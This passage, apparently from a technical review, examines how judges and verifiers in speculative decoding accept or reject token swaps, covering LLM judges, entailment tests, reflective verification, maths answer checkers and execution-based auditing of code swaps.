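GPT-4 came fairly close to the human verdicts, but totals can match even when verdicts on individual texts differ. BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity, was of little use because it averaged between 94.7 and 96.0 for all five attacks. The edits were unusually destructive because the attacks searched for words that would flip a classifier. In speculative decoding, most swaps are harmless and the judge has to catch the few that aren't, so a judge that does well on attacks may not do well there.

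A score needs a cutoff before it can be used to accept or reject anything, while a yes-or-no question makes the judge give a verdict even on unclear cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human annotators on texts from 14 studies. In the studies where the annotators agreed more with each other, the models' average agreement with a human was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that divided people. For most models, small changes to the prompt also altered more verdicts on the divisive texts than on the clear ones. Some of the drop in agreement is unavoidable because divisive texts have no single human verdict to match, but it is still a reason to let the judge abstain.

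*Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) does so with a prompt that compares two claims and allows five verdicts: left correct, right correct, equivalent, both wrong and unknown. The model must first work out the disputed fact itself and assess each claim. It should answer "unknown" if the question doesn't settle the fact or if the claims concern different things. The software treats a malformed or cut-off reply as no decision. This is sensible, because a script that counts everything except "different" as "same" will accept a swap whenever it fails to parse the reply.

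These five verdicts mix two standards, though. "6+1=8" and "6 plus 1 equals 8" mean the same thing and are both wrong, so the judge could defend either "equivalent" or "both wrong". An auditor who uses the same-meaning standard should ask only whether the meaning is the same, and ask about correctness separately.

### Two-way entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog", but not the other way round. If each text entails the other, they mean the same thing. A small classifier can check both directions without generating text, so this takes much less compute than prompting a large model.

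In *Beyond Tokens*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this test in SemanticSpec, a form of speculative decoding that drafts and checks whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens. They built it partly because they distrust prompted judges such as the one in SpecReason, an earlier system in which the target model scores each drafted step from 1 to 10. Their classifier, a version of the small language model DeBERTa, labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They sample 20 versions of a step, group those that entail each other, and use each group's share of the samples as the probability of its meaning, so a meaning shared by 12 of the 20 gets a probability of 0.6. They then train a predictor to estimate these probabilities from hidden states, so the entailment test doesn't run during decoding.

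They also used the test to count how often exact matching rejects a harmless step. Of 20,496 pairs of steps, one from each model, 9,396 had the same meaning according to the test. Of those, 5,315 contained at least one token that exact matching would reject. They report that the models agreed in 56.5% of cases while exact matching rejected the draft, but that figure is a share of the pairs with the same meaning, and the share of all pairs is 25.9%.

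Someone deciding whether to relax the exact rule needs to know what share of its rejections are harmless. The other 11,100 pairs differed in meaning according to the test, so they must also have differed in at least one token. That makes 16,415 pairs with a rejection. According to the test, the meaning was the same in 32% of them and different in the rest.

All of these figures rely on the automatic entailment test, so its mistakes affect every percentage. Dong and colleagues examined how much error their system can tolerate. When they randomly moved 10% of the training samples into the wrong groups, accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 89.2% to 86.6%. At 30% it fell to 71.7%, below the 77.5% they got by replacing the predictor's output with random numbers. This experiment doesn't measure how many mistakes DeBERTa makes. Those mistakes are also unlikely to be random, and consistently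 missing changed numbers could do more damage than the same number of random errors.

Maths poses a further problem. Dong and colleagues add the preceding context to both texts before testing them. Suppose the context says that 2x = 6, and one step continues with "so x = 3" and the other with "so 4x = 12". Logically, each text entails the other, because both conclusions already follow from 2x = 6. The same is true of any two correct steps from the same starting point. The test can therefore separate correct steps only if the classifier's standard for entailment is looser than strict logic, and its result for a given pair is hard to predict.

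### Comparing short continuations

A judge can also compare what a model would write next. Some systems let a small model write most of a response and pass only selected tokens to a large one. To train the component that selects them, developers need to know which of the small model's tokens matter. They can have a model briefly continue the text from each of two competing tokens, then ask a language model whether the differences between the two passages matter or are neutral.

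This handles cases that look wrong when the continuation is fixed, such as the earlier example where "of" replaced "together" in "let's add the legs together". The judge compares "together" with "of the dogs and the chicken" and can classify the difference as harmless.

The prompt has to define what counts as neutral. If one passage starts with a count of the boys in a class and the other with a count of the girls, they differ in meaning, but both may lead to the right total. A short continuation can end before an error has any visible effect, or it can include the model's own correction. Since the judge's mistakes go directly into the training data, developers should have people label a sample of the same pairs, using exactly the continuations the judge received.

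### Reflective Verification

A prompt can influence a verifier even when nobody asks for a verdict. In *Think Before You Accept*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) have the target model process the draft twice in one run. The input contains the draft, followed by a remark such as "Oh! I made a mistake! The correct answer is:", a few words of earlier text to show where the draft begins, and the draft again. The model reads from left to right, so the first copy gets its usual probabilities, while the probabilities for the second copy also depend on the whole first copy and the remark.

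The method mixes the two sets of scores, with a weight of 0.7 for the first copy and 0.3 for the second, and converts the result to probabilities. The decoder then applies its normal acceptance rule.

In the earlier example, the target model gave "It is" a probability of 0.7 and "It's" 0.3, and the draft model gave "It's" 0.6. Suppose the target model gives "It's" 0.9 on the second copy, having just read it in the draft. The mixed odds of "It is" against "It's" are (0.7/0.3)^0.7 × (0.1/0.9)^0.3, or about 0.94, so "It's" has a mixed probability of 0.52. The exact rule would then accept "It's" 86% of the time instead of 50%.

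The same arithmetic would help a wrong month just as much if the model gave it a probability of 0.9 the second time. So it matters whether the second probability is high because the model detected that the token is correct or only because it is repeating a passage in its input, as language models tend to do.

Wang and colleagues' test of different prompts suggests that repetition explains much of the gain in speed. They ran it on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems:

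| Text between the two copies | Problems solved | Tokens accepted per check |
|---|---|---|
| No second copy | 65.85% | 6.39 |
| "Oh! I made a mistake! The correct answer is:" | 69.51% | 7.63 |
| "Let me correct myself, the right response is:" | 67.68% | 7.54 |
| "[BACK]" | 67.68% | 7.61 |
| Nothing | 64.63% | 7.45 |

Without any remark, the method still achieved 85% of the best prompt's gain in accepted tokens. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the wording hardly matters. It also means the decoder accepts many more tokens even when nothing prompts the model to reflect. The remark may improve accuracy, but the best and worst prompts differ by only eight problems.

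Wang and colleagues found that the method helped more with a better draft model, and they argue that it therefore doesn't accept tokens indiscriminately. But repetition could produce the same pattern, because a small boost is enough to get tokens accepted if they were already close, and a better draft contains more of those. Benchmark scores mostly held steady or rose slightly, while decoding became 5% to 15% faster. These scores don't measure the false-acceptance rate, because a model often recovers from a bad token.

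### A judge that almost always answered SAME

Yoon and colleagues used a prompted judge for a baseline called AutoJudge+. To cover tasks without a checkable answer, it supplements AutoJudge's labels for maths and code with the judge's verdicts, SAME or DIFFERENT, on swaps in responses to Dolly15k, a general instruction dataset. They don't identify the model or the prompt, and they don't make clear whether they regenerated the text after each swap.

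They don't report the judge's verdicts separately, but subtracting AutoJudge's label counts from AutoJudge+'s should recover them:

| | Llama: all labels | Llama: acceptable | Qwen: all labels | Qwen: acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJudge+ | 39,069 | 37,261 | 55,757 | 44,067 |
| AutoJudge | 14,896 | 13,633 | 24,748 | 13,068 |
| Difference (Dolly swaps) | 24,173 | 23,628 | 31,009 | 30,999 |

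The judge accepted 97.7% of the Llama swaps and 99.97% of the Qwen swaps. It answered DIFFERENT 545 times for Llama and 10 times for Qwen.

This calculation makes two assumptions. The first is that the ambiguous "Label Rate" column counts acceptable labels. If it counts unacceptable ones, the judge rejected almost everything, which seems unlikely because so many swaps only change punctuation or spacing. Under either reading, the judge gave nearly the same answer every time.

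The second assumption is that Yoon and colleagues carried the AutoJudge data over unchanged. If they reran the labelling, the maths and code labels, which are known to be unstable, could have changed. The Llama result would still hold, because AutoJudge+ has only 1,808 unacceptable Llama labels in total. Even if all of them came from Dolly, the judge would have accepted 92.5% of the swaps. For Qwen, the same worst case gives 62%, so the 99.97% figure depends heavily on the assumption.

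By comparison, SelfJudge's likelihood labels accept about 61% of swaps on the same reading of the column. That figure covers maths, code and Dolly together, so the gap could come from the mix of data rather than the judge. If the likelihood score also accepted 97.7% of those 24,173 Llama swaps, accepting 41% of the rest would give 61% overall.

High acceptance alone doesn't prove false acceptance, because the swaps might nearly all be harmless. But it does limit how good the judge can be. Let *r* be the share of swaps that the judge rejects and *m* the share that really change the meaning. Even if every rejection is right, the judge catches at most *r*/*m* of the harmful swaps, so its false-acceptance rate is at least 1 − *r*/*m*:

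| If this share of swaps changes the meaning | False-acceptance rate, Llama | False-acceptance rate, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | No lower limit | At least 96.8% |
| 5% | At least 54.9% | At least 99.4% |
| 10% | At least 77.5% | At least 99.7% |

Nobody has published the true share of these swaps that change the meaning, but it is hard to believe that only ten of the 31,009 disagreements between a 0.5-billion-parameter draft model and a 7-billion-parameter model did. The judge may well have answered a broader question than intended. If it saw two complete responses that differed in one unmarked token, it could fairly have answered SAME for almost any pair.

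A classifier learns very little about meaning from labels like these. In the Qwen data, 47% of the maths and code swaps are labelled unacceptable, but almost none of the Dolly swaps are. A classifier can therefore do well on the training data by recognising ordinary prose and accepting every swap in it.

Rerunning the judge wouldn't expose the problem, because a judge that always answers SAME agrees with itself perfectly. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) relied partly on reruns to check how GPT-5-mini sorted the tokens of maths solutions by function. Repeated runs agreed on more than 90% of tokens on average across 1,000 examples, but the manual check covered only 20 solutions. These checks may be enough for studying broad trends, which is the paper's aim, but they can't establish how often the labels are right.

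### Marking where an error begins

A language model could also replace the annotators behind Judge Decoding. Bachmann and colleagues rejected language models as too imprecise for marking mistakes, citing similar findings by Tyen and colleagues from 2024. Models do agree closely with people when rating whole answers.

Later results are more mixed. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate the first wrong step in a student's maths solution, even when given a correct reference solution. They did markedly better when given a corrected version of the student's solution, probably because a reference solution may use a different method, while a corrected version differs from the original mainly where the error is.

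*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the steps taken by AI agents that use tools. The strongest model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) offers an explanation. A wrong step can look plausible until its consequences appear, so a judge that reads step by step may reject a later step instead.

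Newer models are probably better at this, and researchers already use them as judges. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to mark the earliest wrong step in maths solutions. The model had the reference solution, the correct answer and instructions not to count a step that reasons correctly from an earlier wrong result. It could also answer that there was no error.

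That last option matters when comparing results. The main prompt in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tells the model that its final answer is wrong and requires it to name one step as the source. This is a fair test of locating errors, but it can't show whether the model would otherwise have accepted the flawed solution as sound.

Labels for Judge Decoding must be even more precise, because they apply to tokens rather than steps. If an answer goes wrong at token 40 and the model marks token 60, 20 tokens are labeled "correct" in the training data, including the one that caused the error. A judge that only has to assess a swap avoids this problem, because the program that makes the swap can record exactly where it is.

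## Maths answers: harmless rewording and changed quantities

Most swaps in a maths solution change only the wording, but one changed digit, unit or operator can make the solution wrong. Yoon and colleagues list the swaps that the exact rule rejected but SelfJudge most often accepted on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. They present the list as evidence that a verifier trained without human labels can recognise tokens that preserve meaning.

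### What SelfJudge accepted

Here are seven of those swaps, with invented examples of where each one works and where it fails:

| Type | Swap | Times accepted | Works in | Fails in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonym | "solve" → "find" | 22 | "solve the last unknown" | "solve the equation" |
| Near-synonym | "calculate" → "find" | 7 | "calculate the total" | Almost nowhere |
| Near-synonym | "number" → "amount" | 2 | "the number of apples" | "the number is 8", said of eight quarters worth $2 |
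| Notation | "x" → `*` | 4 | "3 x 4" | "2x = 6", where x is the unknown |
| Notation | "/" → "per" | 2 | "4 miles / hour" | "12 / 4 = 3" |
| Sentence opener | "Let" → "To" | 5 | Only where the later text adapts | "Let x be her speed" |
| Sentence opener | "Next" → "Now" | 3 | "Next, add the miles" | Almost nowhere |

Only the changes from "calculate" to "find" and from "Next" to "Now" are safe in nearly every context. Changing "Let" to "To" breaks almost any sentence if the rest of the text is fixed, but a decoder can continue with wording that fits, such as "To find her speed". Changing "solve" to "find" can change the task, because solving an equation is different from finding one. An asterisk can cause trouble even between two numbers, because many chat interfaces use a pair of asterisks to mark italics, so `3*4*5` appears as 345 with an italic 4.

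Yoon and colleagues interpret the swap from "x" to `*` as a sign that SelfJudge recognises when an operation stays the same. They may be right, but the list omits the surrounding text, so readers can't check whether any of the four x's was an unknown rather than a multiplication sign.

Many of the other entries change punctuation or line breaks. These changes rarely matter to a human reader, but they can cause errors in a program that extracts the final answer.

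Changed quantities are also hard to spot in a list ranked by frequency. There are 90 ways to replace one digit with another. If SelfJudge had accepted 45 wrong digits, spread evenly across those pairs, most pairs would have appeared once or not at all, and "solve" to "find" would still have topped the list. An auditor should therefore count swaps by type, for example with all digit-for-digit swaps in one group and all unit swaps in another.

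### Five swaps in one solution

Sun and colleagues illustrate the difference between real errors and harmless changes with a problem about a hiker, Marissa. She hikes 12 miles, covering 4 miles in the first hour and 2 miles in the second. How fast must she walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour (mph) overall? Here is one way to solve it:

1. To average 4 mph over 12 miles, she must finish in 12/4 = 3 hours.
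2. In the first hour, her speed is 4/1 = 4 mph, so she is on pace.
3. Next, her speed is 2/1 = 2 mph, so she falls 2 miles behind.
4. With 1 hour left, she must cover 4 + 2 = 6 miles.
5. Her speed for the rest of the hike must be 6 mph.

The table below shows five swaps, applied one at a time. After each swap, the model writes a new continuation. The third column gives a plausible example.

| Step | Swap | How the text goes on | Final answer | The step itself |
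|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "Next" → "Now" | As before | 6 mph, right | Correct |
| 4 | "4" → "12" | "12 − 6 = 6 miles" | 6 mph, right | Correct |
| 1 | "hours" → "miles" | As before | 6 mph, right | Wrong |
| 2 | "1" → "4" | "4/4 = 1 mph, so she is 3 miles behind" | 9 mph, wrong | Wrong |
| 5 | "rest" → "whole" | "hike must be 4 mph" | 4 mph, wrong | True, but answers another question |

Changing "4" to "12" does no harm, because subtracting the 6 miles already walked from 12 is another valid route to the answer. A rule that rejected every changed number would reject this one too. But the verifier has to decide after seeing only "she must cover 12", before the subtraction that makes the step correct.

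Changing "hours" to "miles" is the opposite case. "She must finish in 3 miles" is nonsense, but the later steps use only the number 3, so the final answer stays the same. The change therefore counts as unimportant under the final-answer standard.

The swap from 4/1 to 4/4 is the real error in Sun and colleagues' example. In this solution, it puts Marissa 3 miles behind after the first hour and 5 miles behind after the second, so she would need to cover 4 + 5 = 9 miles in the last hour. But the model might instead write "4/4 = 4 mph", because it can work out the right speed from the question. The final answer would then be right even though the equation is false. The same swap can therefore get opposite final-answer labels in two runs, while a person checking the step would mark it wrong both times.

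Sun and colleagues describe the miscalculated quantity as a time, although 4 miles divided by 1 hour is a speed. The expression 4/4 correctly calculates the time, because 4 miles at 4 mph takes one hour. A verifier therefore can't judge the second 4 without knowing which quantity the sentence is about.

### Checking final answers with rules

Labelling a swap by the final answer requires checking whether the old and new answers are equivalent. Symbolic checkers use fixed rules to clean up the text and then compare the strings, the numerical values or the algebra. A language model can also do the checking, either prompted or trained for the task. Most of the evidence on both methods comes from reinforcement learning, where a checker compares a model's answer with a reference answer and rewards a match. In that work, a false positive is a wrong answer that passes, which corresponds to a false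 acceptance, and a false negative is a correct answer that fails, which corresponds to a false rejection.

Symbolic checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured these false rejections by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that were certain to keep their value, then running four checkers on the results, which produced 307,420 verdicts. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. Two configurations of the same library, math-verify, accepted 53.8% and 79.9%. The default configuration reads answers written in LaTeX, the usual code for typesetting maths.

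| Harmless rewrite | Checker | False rejections | Pairs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace and punctuation | math-verify, default | 37.2% | 15,704 |
| Whitespace and punctuation | String rules | 4.4% | 15,704 |
| Sets | math-verify, default | 37.5% | 634 |
| Square roots | math-verify, default | 0.2% | 404 |
| Square roots | String rules | 35.1% | 404 |
| Fractions and decimals | String rules | 25.4% | 1,725 |

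Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the default configuration's failures on the kinds of input it is meant to handle. A full stop after the answer could be enough to cause a failure. Punctuation and line breaks are also among the swaps that SelfJudge accepts most often. If one of them falls right after the final answer, the checker may report a changed answer, and the harmless swap will be labelled as important.

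One of the four checkers also wrongly accepted 16% of 1,287 off-by-one answers, while the other three rejected all of them. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller. Most GSM8K answers are small, so a test on that benchmark could easily miss the problem, which would then appear on questions about salaries or populations.

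### Checking final answers with a language model

Language models handle unusual formats better than rule-based checkers, but they accept more wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports one comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

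Suppose an auditor labels 1,000 swaps, of which 900 keep the answer and 100 change it. At those rates, the rule-based checker would mislabel about 94 harmless swaps as harmful and correctly label all 100 harmful ones. The language model would mislabel about 146 harmless swaps and label 34 harmful ones as harmless. Both would probably mislabel fewer harmless swaps in practice, because the two answers come from the same model and usually have the same format, but this wouldn't reduce the number of harmful swaps the language model misses.

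Gupta and Joshi also cite a reward model (a model that scores answers for use in training) that rejected 39.2% of correct answers but accepted only 2% of wrong ones. Because checkers can err in either direction, an auditor has to measure both error rates for the particular checker.

The form of the answer makes a large difference. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, had people label 2,000 answers to 1,000 questions in maths, logic and general reasoning, with one correct and one wrong answer per question. On numerical answers, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 94.8% of the time and math-verify 85.6%. On expressions, the figures were 90.2% and 75.6%. Some narrower categories were harder:

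| Form of answer | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer | 96.9% | 96.9% | 93.8% |
| Several values | 87.1% | 96.8% | 79.0% |
| Formula | 84.6% | 91.5% | 67.7% |
| Equation | 78.1% | 87.5% | 70.3% |

These accuracies don't separate false acceptances from false rejections. Because half the answers are correct and half are wrong, the rates of the two errors add up to twice the overall error rate. For GPT-4o on equations, that sum is about 44%, so it could be rejecting anywhere from none to 44% of correct equations, with false acceptances making up the rest of the sum. Yan and colleagues found that models often rejected correct answers whose values came in a different order or whose formulas weren't simplified, which suggests that false rejections make up a good part of that total.

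Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five strong models had split three to two. Of these, 709 were wrong, an imbalance they attribute to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on this set and math-verify 76%. Neither result is impressive, because a checker that rejected every answer would have scored 70.9%.

### Who is right when the two disagree

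When a language-model judge accepts an answer that a symbolic checker rejects, the judge may be too lenient or the checker may have failed to parse the answer. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) examined such cases in a set of 400 responses. A judge with 8 billion parameters accepted 59 of the 183 responses that the checker rejected, and it accepted every response that the checker accepted. The two disagreed on 22% of responses where the expected answer was a formula and 11% of those where it was a number.

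These figures are upper limits on the small judge's false acceptances if the symbolic checker is always right, but it isn't. The researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 on 997 responses and examined the disagreements without knowing which grader gave which verdict. In about 68% of the cases where only GPT-5.5 accepted the answer, the symbolic checker or a defective reference answer was at fault. One reference answer gave 4884 as the largest palindrome of a certain kind, but the correct answer was 49894. In another case, the model put the correct maximum in one answer box and the points where it occurs in a second, and the checker read only the second.

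The remaining 32% were GPT-5.5's own mistakes. The symbolic checker's mistakes affected about 8.7% of all responses, so GPT-5.5's false acceptances should make up roughly 8.7 × 32/68, or 4.1%. About three-quarters of the responses were wrong, so its false-acceptance rate would be around 5.5%. This estimate assumes that the two graders were right whenever they agreed. The rate is far below the 33.6% for the language model on MATH-500, though the two tests used different problems.

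Judges and fixed rules disagree far less when the answers are integers. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, a GPT-5 judge and fixed rules agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 integer answers. Of the rest, only the judge accepted 351 and only the rules accepted 132. A judge validated on integers may therefore do much worse on formulas.

### Units, rounding and signs

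These studies mostly group answers by their form, so they don't give a model's error rates for a changed unit, a rounded number or a flipped sign. Such rates would also depend on the instructions, because researchers disagree about which differences matter:

- **Form:** *Auditing the Judge* (2026) counts 64 and 64.0 as the same answer on GSM8K, but its stricter rule for the MATH benchmark counts 1/2 and 0.5 as different.
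- **Rounding:** The judge's prompt in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) allows 6.7 for 6.69 on science questions. A prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) allows approximations only if the question or the reference does.
- **Sign:** *CompassVerifier* (2025) accepts an answer with the opposite sign if the question asks for a decrease and one side has written the decrease as a negative number. The prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* tells the judge to preserve signs, without mentioning this exception.
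- **Units:** CompassVerifier accepts different units if the values match after conversion. *TinyV* (2025) treats a missing unit as a formatting issue, so 18.8 matches 18.8°.

How a checker handles units is especially important for swaps. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as equivalent answers that rule-based checkers struggle to match. A checker that converts units would match them and reject "3 minutes". A checker that simply deletes units would reject "180 minutes", because it would compare 3 with 180, and would accept a final answer changed from "3 hours" to "3 minutes", because it would compare 3 with 3.

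### Using both kinds of checker

Huang and colleagues combined the two approaches by running a rule-based checker first and asking a language model only about the answers it rejected. They tested this on parts of a set of 8,000 responses labelled by GPT-4o, whose labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers accepted by the rules alone were correct, but on the hardest dataset the rules accepted only 78% of the correct answers. Adding the model raised the share of correct answers accepted by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still correct.

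The high overall precision comes largely from the easy answers that the rules accept. On the remaining answers, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters had a precision of 0.79, so about one in five of its acceptances was wrong. The best model trained for the task reached 0.90. An auditor who labels swaps this way should record which checker accepted each pair of answers and have a person review a sample of those that only the model accepted.

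The combination can only accept more answers, so it won't correct a rule that accepts 10,001 in place of 10,000. For whole-number answers, exact comparison avoids this error and needs no model.

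## Code answers: line breaks, indentation, names and operators

Swaps in code are easier to audit than swaps in prose, because an auditor can run the program with and without the swap and compare the results. Yoon and colleagues did not run this check for their list of swaps that SelfJudge often accepted on LiveCodeBench. Like the maths list, it gives two tokens and a count for each swap, without the surrounding text.

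### What SelfJudge accepted

Here are seven entries from the list, with invented examples of where each swap works and where it fails:

| Swap | Times accepted | Works in | Fails in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One newline → two | 44 | The gap between two statements | A multi-line string that the program prints |
| Colon and newline → colon and two newlines | 21 | The end of `for p in prices:` | The same kind of string |
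| "of" → newline | 4 | A comment that can end early | `# number of items`, if "items" stays |
| "#" → "total" | 4 | A line that becomes `total = 0` | `# Sort the list`, if the rest stays |
| "==" → "!=" | 3 | Only where the later code adapts | Almost everywhere else |
| "max" → "maximum" | 2 | `# the max value` | `max(a, b)` |
| "count" → "number" | 2 | The first use of a variable | A later use of the same variable |

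Line breaks and indentation make up about three-quarters of the swaps listed. Python ignores blank lines between statements, so most of these swaps don't change what the code does. Because they are so numerous, they also dominate any average, which can hide cases where a judge wrongly accepts a changed operator as meaning-preserving.

Yoon and colleagues include the change from "==" to "!=" in a group of punctuation and bracket changes that they describe as preserving the target model's intention. The list isn't enough to show that this is true for "!=". As with the parity function earlier, the program still works if the model then swaps the branches and fails if it doesn't, so all three cases could be harmless or all three could be bugs.

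The effect of changing "max" to "maximum" depends just as much on context. In a comment, the edit changes nothing. In `max(a, b)`, it makes the program crash, because standard Python has no `maximum` function. NumPy has both functions, but they do different things. If `a` holds −1 and 3, `np.max(a, 0)` returns 3, while `np.maximum(a, 0)` returns 0 and 3. This is worse than a crash, because the program keeps running with the wrong value.

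The same token can also begin a variable name. If the target model would have written `max_sum = 0` and the decoder accepts "maximum", the model can continue with `maximum_sum = 0` and use that name from then on. If the program has already defined `max_sum`, accepting "maximum" in `return max_sum` makes the code refer to a variable that doesn't exist.

Some entries probably aren't as bad as they look. Yoon and colleagues class the change from "#" to "total" as a synonym, but the two aren't synonyms because "#" starts a comment. Most likely, the target model would have written a comment first, while the draft model went straight to a statement such as `total = 0`. Leaving out a comment doesn't affect what the program does.

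### The whitespace trap

Python uses indentation to determine which statements belong to a loop or a function, so two entries in the list look alarming. SelfJudge accepted a seven-space token in place of eight spaces and a newline 7 times, and the reverse 5 times. A line indented by seven spaces in a block indented by eight would stop the program from running.

The indentation probably didn't change. The Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 tokenizers attach a single space to the front of the word that follows it, so they split a line that starts with eight spaces and `return` into a seven-space token and the token " return", which together give eight columns. The other token, eight spaces and a newline, is a blank line with stray spaces. So in the first entry, the target model would have left a blank line, while the draft model went straight to the next line of code.

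An auditor can check this with the tokenizer of the model under test:

```python
from transformers import AutoTokenizer

tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct")
ids = tok.encode("\n        return x", add_special_tokens=False)
print([tok.decode([i]) for i in ids])
```

This should print a newline, seven spaces, " return" and " x" as four separate tokens.

Suppose the target model would have left a blank line after `print(p)` in the function below, and the decoder accepts the seven-space token instead. The model continues with " total", and the result is correct:

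```python
def add_up(prices):
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        print(p)
        total += p
    return total
```

With a fixed continuation, the original seven-space token for the next line is still there, so the line now starts with 7 + 7 + 1 = 15 spaces:

```python
def add_up(prices):
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        print(p)
               total += p
    return total
```

Python refuses to run this version. An auditor who used fixed continuations would record an error that the decoder never makes.

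A real change of indentation can be harder to notice. Replacing the three-space token before " return" with a seven-space token moves the last line into the loop:

```python
def add_up(prices):
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        print(p)
        total += p
        return total
```

This is valid Python, but `add_up([2, 3])` now returns 2 instead of 5. The published list doesn't include this swap, but it has no entries with a count below two. Auditors should therefore sort whitespace swaps by the column where the next statement starts, not by the number of spaces in the token.

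### Did AutoJudge fail on code?

Yoon and colleagues also report how many LiveCodeBench problems each method solved on the first attempt, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target model. They ran both trained verifiers at two thresholds, one chosen for recall and one for F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Top-k accepts any token among the target model's two most probable.

| Method | Tokens accepted per check | Problems solved |
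|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 7.88 | 8.6% |
| Top-k | 13.36 | 0.7% |
| AutoJudge, recall threshold | 15.78 | 0.7% |
| AutoJudge, F1 threshold | 19.63 | 2.1% |
| SelfJudge, recall threshold | 8.12 | 9.7% |
| SelfJudge, F1 threshold | 9.52 | 10.0% |

The benchmark release used in these tests has 880 problems, so AutoJudge's score fell from about 76 solved problems to 6 or 18, which is too large a drop to be chance. SelfJudge's gain, from about 76 to 88, is much less certain, because each percentage has a sampling error of about one point. Without the exact rule, SelfJudge's classifier accepted fewer than two tokens per check and solved 9.2% of the problems. These results show no visible damage from SelfJudge, but they don't establish that it improves code.

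They also don't compare the two verifiers at the same speed. Even at its faster setting, SelfJudge accepted only 21% more tokens than the exact rule, while AutoJudge accepted at least twice as many. SelfJudge might also have failed if it had accepted 16 tokens per check.

Sun and colleagues tested AutoJudge on the same benchmark with Llama models of the same sizes and found no such collapse. It performed about as well as their KL rule, which raised the accepted length from 8.83 to 18.01 with little loss of accuracy. The conflict has three possible explanations.

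Yoon and colleagues fixed their thresholds in advance on held-out data, while Sun and colleagues tried a range and plotted the results. AutoJudge is very sensitive to the threshold. In Sun and colleagues' maths runs, raising it from 0.003 to 0.03 cut accuracy from 87.1% to 80.4%. A threshold that suits a mixture of maths and code could easily be too lenient for code. But leniency can't fully explain the collapse that only one group saw, because both groups roughly doubled the accepted length.

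**Training data.** For this benchmark, Sun and colleagues trained AutoJudge on four-fifths of the coding problems and tested it on the rest. Yoon and colleagues trained one classifier on maths and code together. Their main experiment seems to have used only 220 coding prompts. They report a total of 1,220 prompts, which matches the 500 maths, 220 coding and 500 general prompts they list elsewhere for the same protocol. A classifier trained mainly on maths may fail to identify the tokens that matter in a program. Judge Decoding similarly lost accuracy on code when its training set had no coding examples.

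At a success rate of 8.6%, the target model would solve only about 19 of 220 training problems. If the labels came only from correct programs, the classifier learned about code from very few examples. If they came from all the programs, most came from failed ones, where nearly every token counts as unimportant under the final-answer standard. Sun and colleagues probably had the same problem with their smaller target model, though they had more programs to learn from.

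The low baseline also makes small losses hard to see. A fifth of 880 problems is 176, and 8.6% of those is about 15 working programs. Losing two or three of them would look like a minor drop on a plot, even though it would be a sizeable share. Sun and colleagues would almost certainly have noticed a collapse to 0.7%, which would leave about one.

The most likely explanation is a combination of too little coding data and a threshold chosen on mixed data. If so, the result is a warning about how people set up AutoJudge and only weak evidence against the method. The share of AutoJudge's programs that Python could parse would help to settle this, but that figure is missing. Sun and colleagues found that top-k often produced programs that wouldn't run, and in Yoon and colleagues' test top-k had the same 0.7% success rate as AutoJudge. If AutoJudge's programs failed in the same way, its classifier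 was accepting broken syntax, but if they ran and gave wrong answers, it was missing errors in logic.

### Using execution to get reference labels

Pass rates for whole programs don't show which swaps did the damage. To label individual swaps, an auditor needs the complete program with and without each one, and can then go through these steps:

1. **Parse both programs.** If only the swapped version fails to parse, the swap did harm. If the original also fails, set the pair aside, because it can't show anything about the swap.
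2. **Compare their syntax trees.** A syntax tree records the structure of a program and leaves out comments, blank lines and spacing. Python's built-in `ast` module produces one. If the trees match, the programs behave the same way and need no tests. Remove documentation strings first, since the tree includes them. To recognise a consistently renamed variable, number the local variables in order of appearance and compare again.
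3. **Run both on the same inputs.** Compare the actual outputs, not just the test reports. Where a problem allows several correct answers, use its own checker.
4. **Search for an input that separates them.** Try empty lists, zeros, negative numbers and ties, then random inputs. Use only inputs that the problem allows.
5. **Label the rest "no difference found".** Passing every test doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent, so a person should check a sample.

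The search in step 4 matters most for operators. This function returns the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Changing ">" to ">=" makes no difference for a list of whole numbers. When two numbers tie, the new version replaces the best value with an equal one. The next function returns the position of the largest number:

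```python
def where_largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for i, x in enumerate(xs):
        if x > xs[best]:
            best = i
    return best
```

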